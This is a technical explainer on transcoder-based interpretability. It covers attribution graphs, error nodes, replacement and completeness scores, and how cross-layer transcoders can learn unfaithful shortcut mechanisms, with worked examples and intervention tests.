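3. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs, hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values, and add each e back at its own layer and token.

The first layer's transcoders receive the same input as in step 2, so ŷ + e equals y exactly. The next layer therefore also receives its original input, and so on up to the output. Errors cannot compound because the added constant cancels each one where it arises.

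The local replacement model would match the original model exactly even with a useless transcoder. If every reconstruction were zero, each e would equal y, and the local replacement model would replay the recorded MLP outputs. Exact agreement is therefore not evidence that anyone understands the model.

For example, suppose an MLP computes x² and its transcoder returns x. On a prompt where x is 3, the MLP gives 9 and the transcoder gives 3, so the error is 6. The local replacement computes x + 6, which is 9 on this prompt, although x + 6 is a very different function from x².

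The local replacement model freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators so that the thresholds of the latents are the only nonlinear steps left. With fixed patterns, attention only computes weighted sums, and with fixed denominators, normalisation only multiplies by constants. The input to each latent, before its threshold, is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

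An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active latents, the errors and the most likely next tokens. *circuit-tracer*, an open implementation by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability. As in Dunefsky and colleagues, the edge between two latents is the activation of the earlier one times a weight. Here the weight covers every route between them that passes through no other latent, whether along the residual stream or through the frozen attention.

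An error node carries the error vector e for one layer and one token. Later latents take e as input, so the node has outgoing edges. It has no incoming edges, because the graph treats e as a constant. In the original model, e depends on everything that came before it, but anyone tracing the graph backwards has to stop at the error node.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Since the outputs always match, researchers measure instead how much of the output depends on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues start by taking the absolute value of every edge and dividing each node's incoming edges by their sum. In the resulting matrix A, the entry for target t and source s is the share of t's input that comes from s. The influence matrix adds up paths of every length:

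B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Each entry of A² sums the two-edge paths between a pair of nodes, with each path counted as the product of its edge weights. Higher powers do the same for longer paths, and the series ends because the graph has no loops. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output token's row of B. If the graph has several output tokens, the influence is the average of these entries, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

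Every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of weighted paths that pass only through latents and end at a token. The completeness score is calculated edge by edge. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens rather than error nodes, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output.

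For example, a graph might have a single chain in which the logit of the output token (its score before conversion to a probability) gets 0.9 of its input from latent B, B gets 0.8 from latent A, and A gets 0.8 from a token. Error nodes supply the rest of each input.

| Node | Influence on the logit | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| Latent B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
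| Latent A | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.576 |
| Sum | 2.62 | | 2.196 |

The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.58. The completeness score is 2.196 / 2.62 = 0.84.

The scores differ because a partly explained path adds nothing to the replacement score. An error that feeds into A counts in full against that score, even though the graph correctly shows the error's effect passing from A to B and on to the logit. Completeness counts those later steps as explained. It also doesn't fall with path length the way the replacement score does. If every node got 20% of its input from errors, completeness would be 0.8 for a chain of any length.

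Neither score is a share of a node's actual value, because both ignore signs. Suppose a latent receives +3 from another latent, +1 from one error node and −1 from a second. The errors cancel, so the latent's input is 3 with or without them, but 40% of that input counts as unexplained in both scores.

### The published scores for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for their 18-layer model, using transcoders with 10 million latents in total:

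| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These figures describe a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Each row links to a graph for that prompt. A separate chart of averages over 260 prompts shows that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helps most, and that adding latents brings large but diminishing gains. Shi and colleagues list 39% of influence through error nodes for an 18-layer model. This equals 1 − 0.61, so it probably describes the same single prompt.

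The two kinds of transcoder have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. Path length could account for most of the difference. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from token to output had 2.3 edges with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If every node had the completeness in the table and every path had that average length, the replacement score would be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for per-layer ones. Both are close to the reported values, though the calculation combines two prompts and treats all nodes alike.

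Cross-layer transcoders may therefore score higher mainly because their graphs have fewer steps, rather than because they explain each step better. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the original model does. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, and the cross-layer graph replaces all of them with latents in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may build up the signal in stages. If it does, the cross-layer transcoder has raised its replacement score by skipping steps the model takes.

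### What pruning removes

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, which is too many to read. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then prune the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping those that account for 98% of the influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

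To score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", the results were:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A score for the full graph therefore overstates how much a reader of the pruned graph can explain. The diagrams in the paper are even simpler: they show selected groups of latents and often omit necessary but uninteresting ones, such as those that indicate the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately give no sufficiency score for these diagrams.

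### A prompt made almost entirely of error nodes

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku receives a request for an office macro that searches for passwords. Many of the letters in the request are scrambled, and the capitals are placed at random. The model recognises it as a request for malware and refuses.

Ameisen and colleagues found that latents related to refusal were active just before the model's reply, but they could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They suggest that the text was too unlike typical prompts for the transcoder to reconstruct the activations well.

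The local replacement model still gives exactly the original output on this prompt, so its output does not reveal the failure. An average score over ordinary text would not reveal it either, and deliberately disguised text may be what a safety researcher most needs to explain.

### Gaps that the scores do not count

At least the error nodes make that failure visible. Other gaps leave no trace in either score.

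Frozen attention is the largest of them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", where the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows latents for the earlier "Sally" feeding directly into the prediction, which is correct but leaves out the interesting step. The model attended to "Sally" because it came after an earlier "Aunt", but the graph treats that attention pattern as fixed. No error node represents the missing step, so a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still omit it. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

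Graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress latents for being unable to answer a question. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires explaining why the "can't answer" latents stayed off, but the graph omits them. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

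A mislabelled latent also counts as fully explained. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one latent responded to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could test the latent on every two-digit sum, but no such complete test exists for most latents.

### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

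Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) put reconstruction errors into graphs before local replacement models existed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, they trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of every layer of Pythia-70M. They treated each activation as the sum of its latents and an error, and made both into nodes. Their error nodes can have incoming edges, unlike those in attribution graphs.

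They chose nodes by each node's causal effect on a task. In one task the model has to match a verb to its subject, and the measure is the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". They ran the model on "The teacher" and "The teachers" and estimated how much the measure would change if a node in the first run took its value from the second. The circuit consists of the nodes whose estimated effect, averaged over many such pairs, exceeds a threshold.

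To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average of the task measure, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node is set to its average. As with loss recovered, 0 means the circuit does no better than the baseline and 1 means it does as well as the full model. They scored only the later part of each circuit, because early nodes often respond to specific words that do not recur in the test sentences.

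In the final version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added results for Gemma 2 2B:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that explain most of the performance | 100 | 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in the circuit they studied by hand | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The comparison with neurons favors the SAEs, because an error node counts as one node but holds a whole vector (512 numbers in Pythia-70M), while a neuron holds a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP SAEs did moderate harm, but removing those of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026)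 has since reported that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE latents.

The damage is striking because each SAE looked good on its own. In the 2024 version, the Pythia residual-stream SAEs explained 85 to 96% of the variance, and splicing in any one of them recovered 92 to 97% of the loss. Removing the errors at every layer is a much harder test because the model then gets no correction anywhere along the residual stream. A circuit for one grammatical task may also depend on information that accounts for very little of the variance.

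### What the residual-stream errors carried

The blog post *what is the functional role of sae errors*, from an AI Safety Camp project, repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B with sentence openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls".

The project first found a problem with the faithfulness formula. When the model is unsure which verb is right, the denominator can be close to zero and the score can take extreme values. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83, but the mean was only 0.53 on the roughly one third of prompts where the model was confident. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the others. The project selected nodes with an approximation that takes less compute than the one Marks and colleagues used, so the original scores may not have the same problem.

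The project then set the residual-stream errors at the sentence's last token to their averages in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought it back to between 0.75 and 0.85. The earlier errors therefore seem to matter largely because the model uses them to compute these later latents.

It is less clear why the errors are needed. They might contain partial results that no SAE in the earlier layers captured. A reader of the post suggested that they might instead just keep the activations normal enough for later layers to work. Some evidence counts against this second explanation. Swapping in the error from a sentence with the other grammatical number pushes the model towards the other verb form, so the errors must contain some information about the subject. Both explanations could be partly true.

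In this case, at least, the residual carried part of the computation under study, and a graph that dropped it would have shown the later latents activating without a visible cause.

### Scores from open replications

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders and tested it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama they trained 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, which took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. An example graph for GPT-2, on the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77.

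These scores are well above 0.61 and 0.80, but they don't show that the open transcoders are better. The open transcoders' explained variance was only 0.7 to 0.8, whereas the largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%. If the two groups normalise errors in similar ways, the open transcoders have higher graph scores despite larger reconstruction errors. The prompts may explain this, since short prompts with an obvious answer might need only a few well-learned latents, but *CLT-Forge* does not state which prompts its averages cover.

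Scores also depend on the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* computed both scores on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and both rose as the conversations got longer. This may be because longer conversations spread the computation over more latents, but the paper does not test this. A comparison between two transcoders is therefore fair only if both use the same model and prompts.

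Draye and colleagues also tried to train transcoders directly on the replacement score. Training was unstable and the results were noisy, so they went back to reconstruction error as a stand-in.

### Local and global replacement compared

| | Global replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder errors | Left out, so later layers receive them | Added back as constants |
| Attention | Responds to the altered activations | Stays as in the original run |
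| Valid inputs | Any text | One prompt |
| Agreement with the original output | Has to be measured | Guaranteed |
| Measure of what is missing | Top-token agreement or KL divergence | Replacement and completeness scores |

A global replacement model that gives the right output supports a strong claim of sufficiency. Ameisen and colleagues call this test a "hard" evaluation because one mistake at any step can ruin the result. For the same reason, a failure is hard to interpret. The transcoders may have captured nearly all of the computation and missed one essential step, or they may have captured very little of it.

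With a local replacement model, researchers can make a narrower claim about a single prompt. Given the attention patterns on that prompt, they can state which latents contributed to the output, in what proportions, and what share is unexplained. They can do this even when the global replacement model gives the wrong answer on the prompt, and they can see which layers and tokens the unexplained parts belong to.

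The claim does not carry over to other prompts, because the constants are correct only for the prompt that produced them. In the earlier example, the MLP computes x², the transcoder returns x, and the local model built at x = 3 computes x + 6:

| x | Original (x²) | Global replacement (x) | Local replacement (x + 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

At x = 4 the local model is wrong, though closer than the global one. At x = 1 the transcoder alone would have been right, but adding the old constant makes the answer wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and stays close to it only nearby. For a real prompt, we can find out how far the local model stays accurate only by perturbing both models.

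To make a general claim, a researcher has to build many local models and look for what they share. This is laborious because different prompts can activate different latents for what seems to be the same purpose. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve. Sparse feature circuits avoid some of this work by averaging effects over a set of sentences, so the results apply to a task rather than a single prompt. But an average can hide that a circuit works on half of the sentences and fails on the rest, as happened for verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B.

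## How a small reconstruction error can hide a different mechanism

If a transcoder reproduces an MLP's output exactly but computes it differently, its error nodes are zero and the replacement and completeness scores don't reflect the difference. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training data might still have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's, and could then make large errors on other kinds of text.

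Different procedures can give the same answers, sometimes only on the inputs tested. For example, looking up a product in a multiplication table gives the same answer as long multiplication, but only for products in the table. Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers count two mechanisms as equally faithful if their outputs always agree in tests, even when the readable parts of the transcoder correspond to nothing in the original model.

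### Why the problem is worse for transcoders

An SAE's latents only describe a vector, and the model's own layers still do the computing. A transcoder's latents replace part of that computing, but the training loss compares only the outputs. Training therefore doesn't penalize a latent that activates for the wrong reasons, as long as the outputs match on the training data. Olah warns that the transcoder and the original layer may then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

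This does not mean that transcoders find worse directions than SAEs, since the transcoder's directions in the *Sparse Transformer* test were closer to the true ones than the SAE's. The transcoder had as many latents as the layer had neurons, so it could in principle have copied every neuron exactly, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output direction and that of the closest latent was only 0.709.

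An average cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, although the transcoder's normalised error was only 1%. The average weights rare and common neurons equally, while the error depends mostly on the common ones, so the transcoder may have copied the common neurons much better than 0.709 suggests. Even so, it reached an error of 1% with many latents that did not match the model's own parts.

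### A latent that memorises one input

Olah's toy model has a single layer, which returns the absolute value of each input entry:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A faithful transcoder would have two latents per entry, one for positive values and one for negative values. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder trained on these data learned almost exactly the expected latents.

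Olah then repeated one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the data. When p made up 5% of the data, a new kind of latent appeared, which fires on p and writes p to the output:

output = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The original layer treats p like any other input, so this latent represents something the layer does not do. With just the first three entries, p = (1, 1, 1). If λ = 1 and b = 2, then at x = p the product p·x is 3, the ReLU gives 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1), which is exactly right. For this input, the memorising solution needs only one active latent, compared with three for the faithful solution.

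| Input | Original layer | Memorising latent alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the original layer, lowering the second input changes only the second output. With the memorising latent, the same change lowers all three outputs. An explanation based on this latent would wrongly imply that the first output depends on the second input.

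The table assumes that no other latent fires. In Olah's trained transcoder, the latents for the three separate entries still existed but had rotated so that they did not fire on p. They might supply some of the missing output on inputs close to p.

Memorising latents form only if the data contain a repeated input, p, and the training loss penalises active latents. Olah varied the frequency of p and the size of the penalty, and found that the amount of memorisation depended on their product. This makes sense, because a memorising latent reduces the number of active latents by two each time p appears. It therefore lowers the average penalty per input by twice the penalty for one active latent times the frequency of p. If p makes up 5% of inputs, the reduction is a tenth of the penalty for one active latent.

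The memorising latent adds very little error on other inputs. With b = 2, it fires only if the first three entries add up to more than 2, which requires all three to be non-zero. If each entry is non-zero a tenth of the time, it fires on about one ordinary input in 48,000. More of the error comes from the rotated latents, which are no longer exactly right when they fire on other inputs.

The same latent would be faithful if the layer had memorised p, and Olah thinks that real models very likely memorise some of their data. Reconstruction error at p is zero whether or not the layer memorised p, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. In this example, Olah largely removed the memorising latent by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian.

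### A transcoder that skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong in another way, because its early latents can write directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study listed on the ICML 2026 conference site, demonstrates this on a two-layer model built by hand. The model computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

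e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f equals 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and i is 1. Otherwise, i is 0.

The study trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. The transcoder reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but no second-layer latent fired. It used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table. Four of them each fired on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they wrote both the first layer's outputs and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero.

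A graph built from this transcoder would show the inputs producing the final answer directly, without the intermediate results. In the model, the answer depends entirely on those results, and blocking the connection between the layers breaks the computation. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model also reconstructed it perfectly, but their second-layer latent took e, f, g and h as inputs, as the real neuron does.

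Sparsity again favours the shortcut. A second-layer latent that copied the real neuron would be active on 4 of the 16 inputs, while having first-layer latents that are already active write the answer as well adds no active latents. The case also resembles Olah's example, because a model with only 16 possible inputs sees each of them repeatedly.

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use also depends on the length of a latent's joined decoder vectors, but additional decoders still add little to it. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the joined vector has length √16 = 4, whereas 16 separate latents would have a total length of 16. The tanh in the penalty further reduces the increase for latents that are already strongly active.

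The study proposes adding up the lengths separately for each layer but does not test this. In an informal attempt on Qwen 3 models, doing so made little difference to how the active latents were spread over layers. This could be because tanh levels off, so additional length adds almost nothing to the penalty on a latent already near the maximum.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Researchers do not know the true steps a real language model takes, so the evidence there is indirect. If cross-layer transcoders move computation into early latents, more latents should be active in early layers than in later ones. The study trained a cross-layer transcoder and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 latents per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had a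 similar number of active latents at every layer.

The study also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. Positive contributions to the top output came about evenly from all depths with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Different groups had trained the two sets of Gemma transcoders, so differences in training could explain some of this contrast.

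Neither result shows that the transcoder skipped any steps. A cross-layer transcoder is supposed to merge latents that repeat the same information over several layers, and merging them correctly would also move activity towards the early layers.

Active latents are not always concentrated in the early layers either. When Zhuo and colleagues let their transcoder share 360 active latents across 36 layers, layer 3 received 13.8 on average, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. They attribute the extra latents in early layers to the low overhead of additional decoders. But layer 16, in the middle of the network, received the most, 14.4.

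In a per-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski separated the latents that closely match a single MLP neuron from the rest. The matching latents alone agreed with the MLP's Jacobian as well as the full transcoder did, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The other latents reached only about 0.05, so they contributed little to reproducing how the layer responds to small changes.

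In two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents that wrote mostly to later layers were less similar to any single neuron in the layer they read from. The correlation ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are unfaithful. However, a latent that correctly combined the outputs of neurons in several layers would also not closely match any single neuron.

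### Two explanations of the same prediction

Researchers risk drawing different conclusions about a model depending on which transcoder they use. The study's example is a passage from the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell".

With per-layer transcoders, the prediction comes from two groups of late latents. One promotes forms of "sell" and related words, and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Together they suggest that the model applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction. With the cross-layer transcoder, the important latents connect mainly to latents in the first two layers, and most of these early latents respond to particular tokens or fire on almost everything. This suggests pure memorisation, and the researchers found no equivalent of the verb-list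 latents.

The verb-list latents seem to correspond to something general in the model. They fired on 11 of 20 new texts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence the model could not have memorised.

This test supports the explanation from the per-layer transcoders by showing that changing these latents can alter the verb's form, but it does not show that the model normally relies on them to produce the memorised word. According to the study, the model might use a lookup table here, in which case the intermediate steps would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

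The two graphs for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" differ in a similar way. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforce one another. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues consider the cross-layer graph unfaithful to the extent that the interaction also occurs in the original model.

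The cross-layer study offers a way to tell harmless merging from a skipped step. If successive layers write along the same direction, they are strengthening one result, which a single latent can represent. If a later layer reads one direction and writes along a very different one, it has carried out a new step. By this test, merging a run of Copenhagen latents would be harmless, but going from Copenhagen to Denmark would normally count as a step that an explanation should show.

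### Does matching every layer prevent the problem?

One reason for optimism is that a transcoder has to match the original model at every layer, not only at the end. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. If two had to hold the same list in memory after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this constraint, together with varied training data, also reduces the problem for cross-layer transcoders.

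The absolute-value model has only one layer to match. The transcoder matches the model's output at p exactly but still uses a different mechanism. The constraint can therefore limit how far the mechanisms diverge between layers, but not what happens inside a layer. More varied data would help, because the transcoder benefits less from memorising p when p is rarer.

In the XOR model, neither safeguard worked for the cross-layer transcoder. Its training data included every possible input, and it matched both layers perfectly, but it computed the second result from the original inputs instead of from the first result. The comparison with sorting does not hold because a cross-layer latent does not have to use the state after one step to produce the state after the next.

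A per-layer transcoder is more constrained because only second-layer latents can produce the second layer's output. But those latents read the residual stream, which still contains a, b, c and d alongside the intermediate results. Four latents could have detected the four true combinations directly, with no more active latents per input than the faithful solution. The transcoder learned the real step, although matching every layer's output did not require it.

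### Is a shortcut harmless if its predictions hold?

Another reply is that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The memorising latent in Olah's model matters by this standard, because it leads to wrong predictions on inputs close to p. Ordinary inputs rarely fall there, but a researcher who wants to know why a model recognises a memorised passage will often test such inputs by changing part of the passage.

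The XOR shortcut is a harder case. It is possible to build one by hand that replaces the two steps with a single layer of four latents. The latent for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) is

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

and the other three have the signs of a − b, of c − d, or of both reversed. The sum of the four latents is the shortcut's answer. The table compares it with the original model, including on inputs other than +1 and −1.

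| Input (a, b, c, d) | e + f | g + h | Original answer | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1.5, −1.5) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two methods agree whenever all the inputs lie between −1 and 1. If both pairs differ by more than 1, each method adds the two differences and subtracts 3. If one pair differs by less than 1, both methods give 0, because the other pair cannot differ by more than 2. They disagree only on inputs outside this range, such as those in the last row. The study did not report how its trained transcoder behaves on such inputs, and that transcoder's latents may be less well behaved than the hand-built ones.

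Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers within this range can use the shortcut, but it gives wrong predictions about changes inside the model. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting e to zero lowers the model's answer from 1 to 0, but the shortcut's answer stays at 1 because it does not depend on e. A researcher who used the shortcut to decide which part of the model to edit or monitor would miss the intermediate step that the answer depends on.

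## Testing the mechanism by intervention

Setting e to zero exposes the XOR shortcut even though its answers are right, and researchers apply the same logic to language models. If two models share a mechanism, the same internal change should have the same downstream effects in both. Different effects therefore show that the mechanisms differ, even if the models' outputs matched before the change.

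Researchers often make the change only in the original model and compare the result with their prediction from an attribution graph. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the latents belong to the transcoder, but the effects of manipulating them appear in the original model's output. A wrong prediction therefore counts against the proposed mechanism, while a correct one supports only the part that the change affected.

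### Checks on single prompts

Ameisen and colleagues typically changed a group of related latents together, multiplying their activations by a factor such as −1 and adjusting the MLP outputs to match. Because a cross-layer latent writes to many layers, this method can count its effect twice. For example, a change at layer 2 may already alter layer 3's MLP output, so adding the latent's own contribution to layer 3 would double the effect. To avoid this, they computed the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, held them fixed, and let the model run normally only after the last layer in the range.

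One test used the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, separate groups of latents compute the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, the last-digit latents weakened, the size latents barely changed, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. The last digit matches what adding 9 to itself would give. But reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 produced 91, whereas adding 6 to itself predicts 92. The results support the separation into two paths better than the explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

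Ameisen and colleagues call such checks "very coarse". They change several latents at once, look mainly at whether other latents go up or down, and typically use the layer range with the largest effect. Setting latents to zero often changed the output too little, so they used negative multiples, and one group in an acronym prompt needed a factor of −5. They suspect that each intervention captures its mechanism only partly. A larger negative factor also moves activations further from their natural values, so an effect at −5 is weaker evidence about what the latents normally do.

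Some of the predictions were almost certain to hold. With attention patterns frozen, the direct effect of latent A on a later latent B is a linear calculation that uses the same weights in the graph and in the model. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, changing A is almost guaranteed to have the predicted effect on B. The effect on C is the real test because it depends on how the original MLPs respond.

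### Graph influence and ablation effects

To test more than a few chosen mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and used KL divergence to measure how far each ablation changed the model's output. A latent's influence on the output, summed over all paths through the graph, predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation alone.

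They then measured effects between latents by removing each latent's contribution from three consecutive layers, starting with its own, and recording how much the activations of later latents changed as a share of their original values. The Spearman correlation between graph influence and these changes was 0.72, where 1 would mean that pairs with more influence always had larger effects and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

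A value of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs pick out many of the important connections. But a ranking can be right even when the predicted sizes are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues ignored signs, so the score does not measure whether the graphs correctly separate excitation from inhibition. Direct connections, which the method tends to confirm automatically, may also have raised the score.

### Comparing the models' responses at every layer

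A broader test compares the activations of the original model with those of the local replacement model, which has the transcoder errors added back:

1. Hold the attention patterns fixed in both models, so that they agree exactly on the unchanged prompt.
2. Make the same change to both at one layer and one token.
3. Run both models onward. At each later layer, subtract the activation from the unchanged run to get the effect of the change, d in the original and d̂ in the replacement.
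4. Compare the two effects:

cosine similarity = (d · d̂) / (‖d‖ ‖d̂‖)

normalised error = ‖d̂ − d‖² / ‖d‖²

The error constants are the same in both runs of the replacement, so subtracting one run from the other removes them. This exposes a useless transcoder whose latents never fire, because its MLP outputs would not respond to the change.

Cosine similarity measures only direction, while normalised error also depends on size. Suppose the effect in the original model is (4, 3):

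| Effect in the replacement | Cosine similarity | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1 | 0 |
| (8, 6) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (0, 0) | undefined | 1 |

Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the residual stream of their 18-layer model in random directions, along latents' encoder vectors, and by changing an earlier latent. They consider changing an earlier latent the most realistic. The model may hardly use the random directions, and the replacement is most sensitive to perturbations along encoder vectors.

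One layer after the change, cosine similarity was about 0.8 and normalised error about 0.4. The table gives the same values for (5, 0), an effect of the right size that points 37 degrees away from the true one. This comparison is rough because both figures are averages. Both models also carry the original change forward in the residual stream alongside their responses to it, so some of the agreement there doesn't come from similar responses.

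The local replacement and the original model disagreed more in later layers. The direction of the replacement's effects became gradually less accurate, and their size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. In the original model, a change that increases the norm of the residual stream also increases the denominator by which the next layer divides its input, which limits the effect. The local replacement keeps the old denominators, so it lacks this limit.

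Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better but did slightly worse on the direction of effects and noticeably worse on their size. Someone choosing a transcoder by reconstruction error would therefore have chosen one that responds less like the original model.

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders' normalised error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest set it built up slightly faster over several layers. The result doesn't clearly favour either kind, even though cross-layer transcoders can skip steps, as they did in the XOR model. Skipping steps also leaves fewer places for errors to accumulate, which may offset some of its harm on this test.

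These results seem to conflict with the many successful checks on single prompts. This may be partly because those checks required only a few groups of latents to move in the right direction, whereas this test compares whole vectors. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that they can predict effects reasonably well a few layers after a change, but much less well many layers later.

### Very small changes and the Jacobian

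A layer's response to a very small change is its Jacobian multiplied by the change. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, therefore measured faithfulness by the cosine similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and that of the MLP it replaces. On the same 18-layer model, this similarity also appeared to fall as transcoders grew.

The difficulty arises partly because a transcoder has few active latents, and each responds only to changes along its encoder vector. If 50 latents are active and the input has 2,500 dimensions, small changes to the input in at least 2,450 independent directions have no effect on the transcoder's output. The original MLP probably responds to changes in many of these directions.

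Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing latents with small matrices:

output = Σ φ(e · x − b) · UVx

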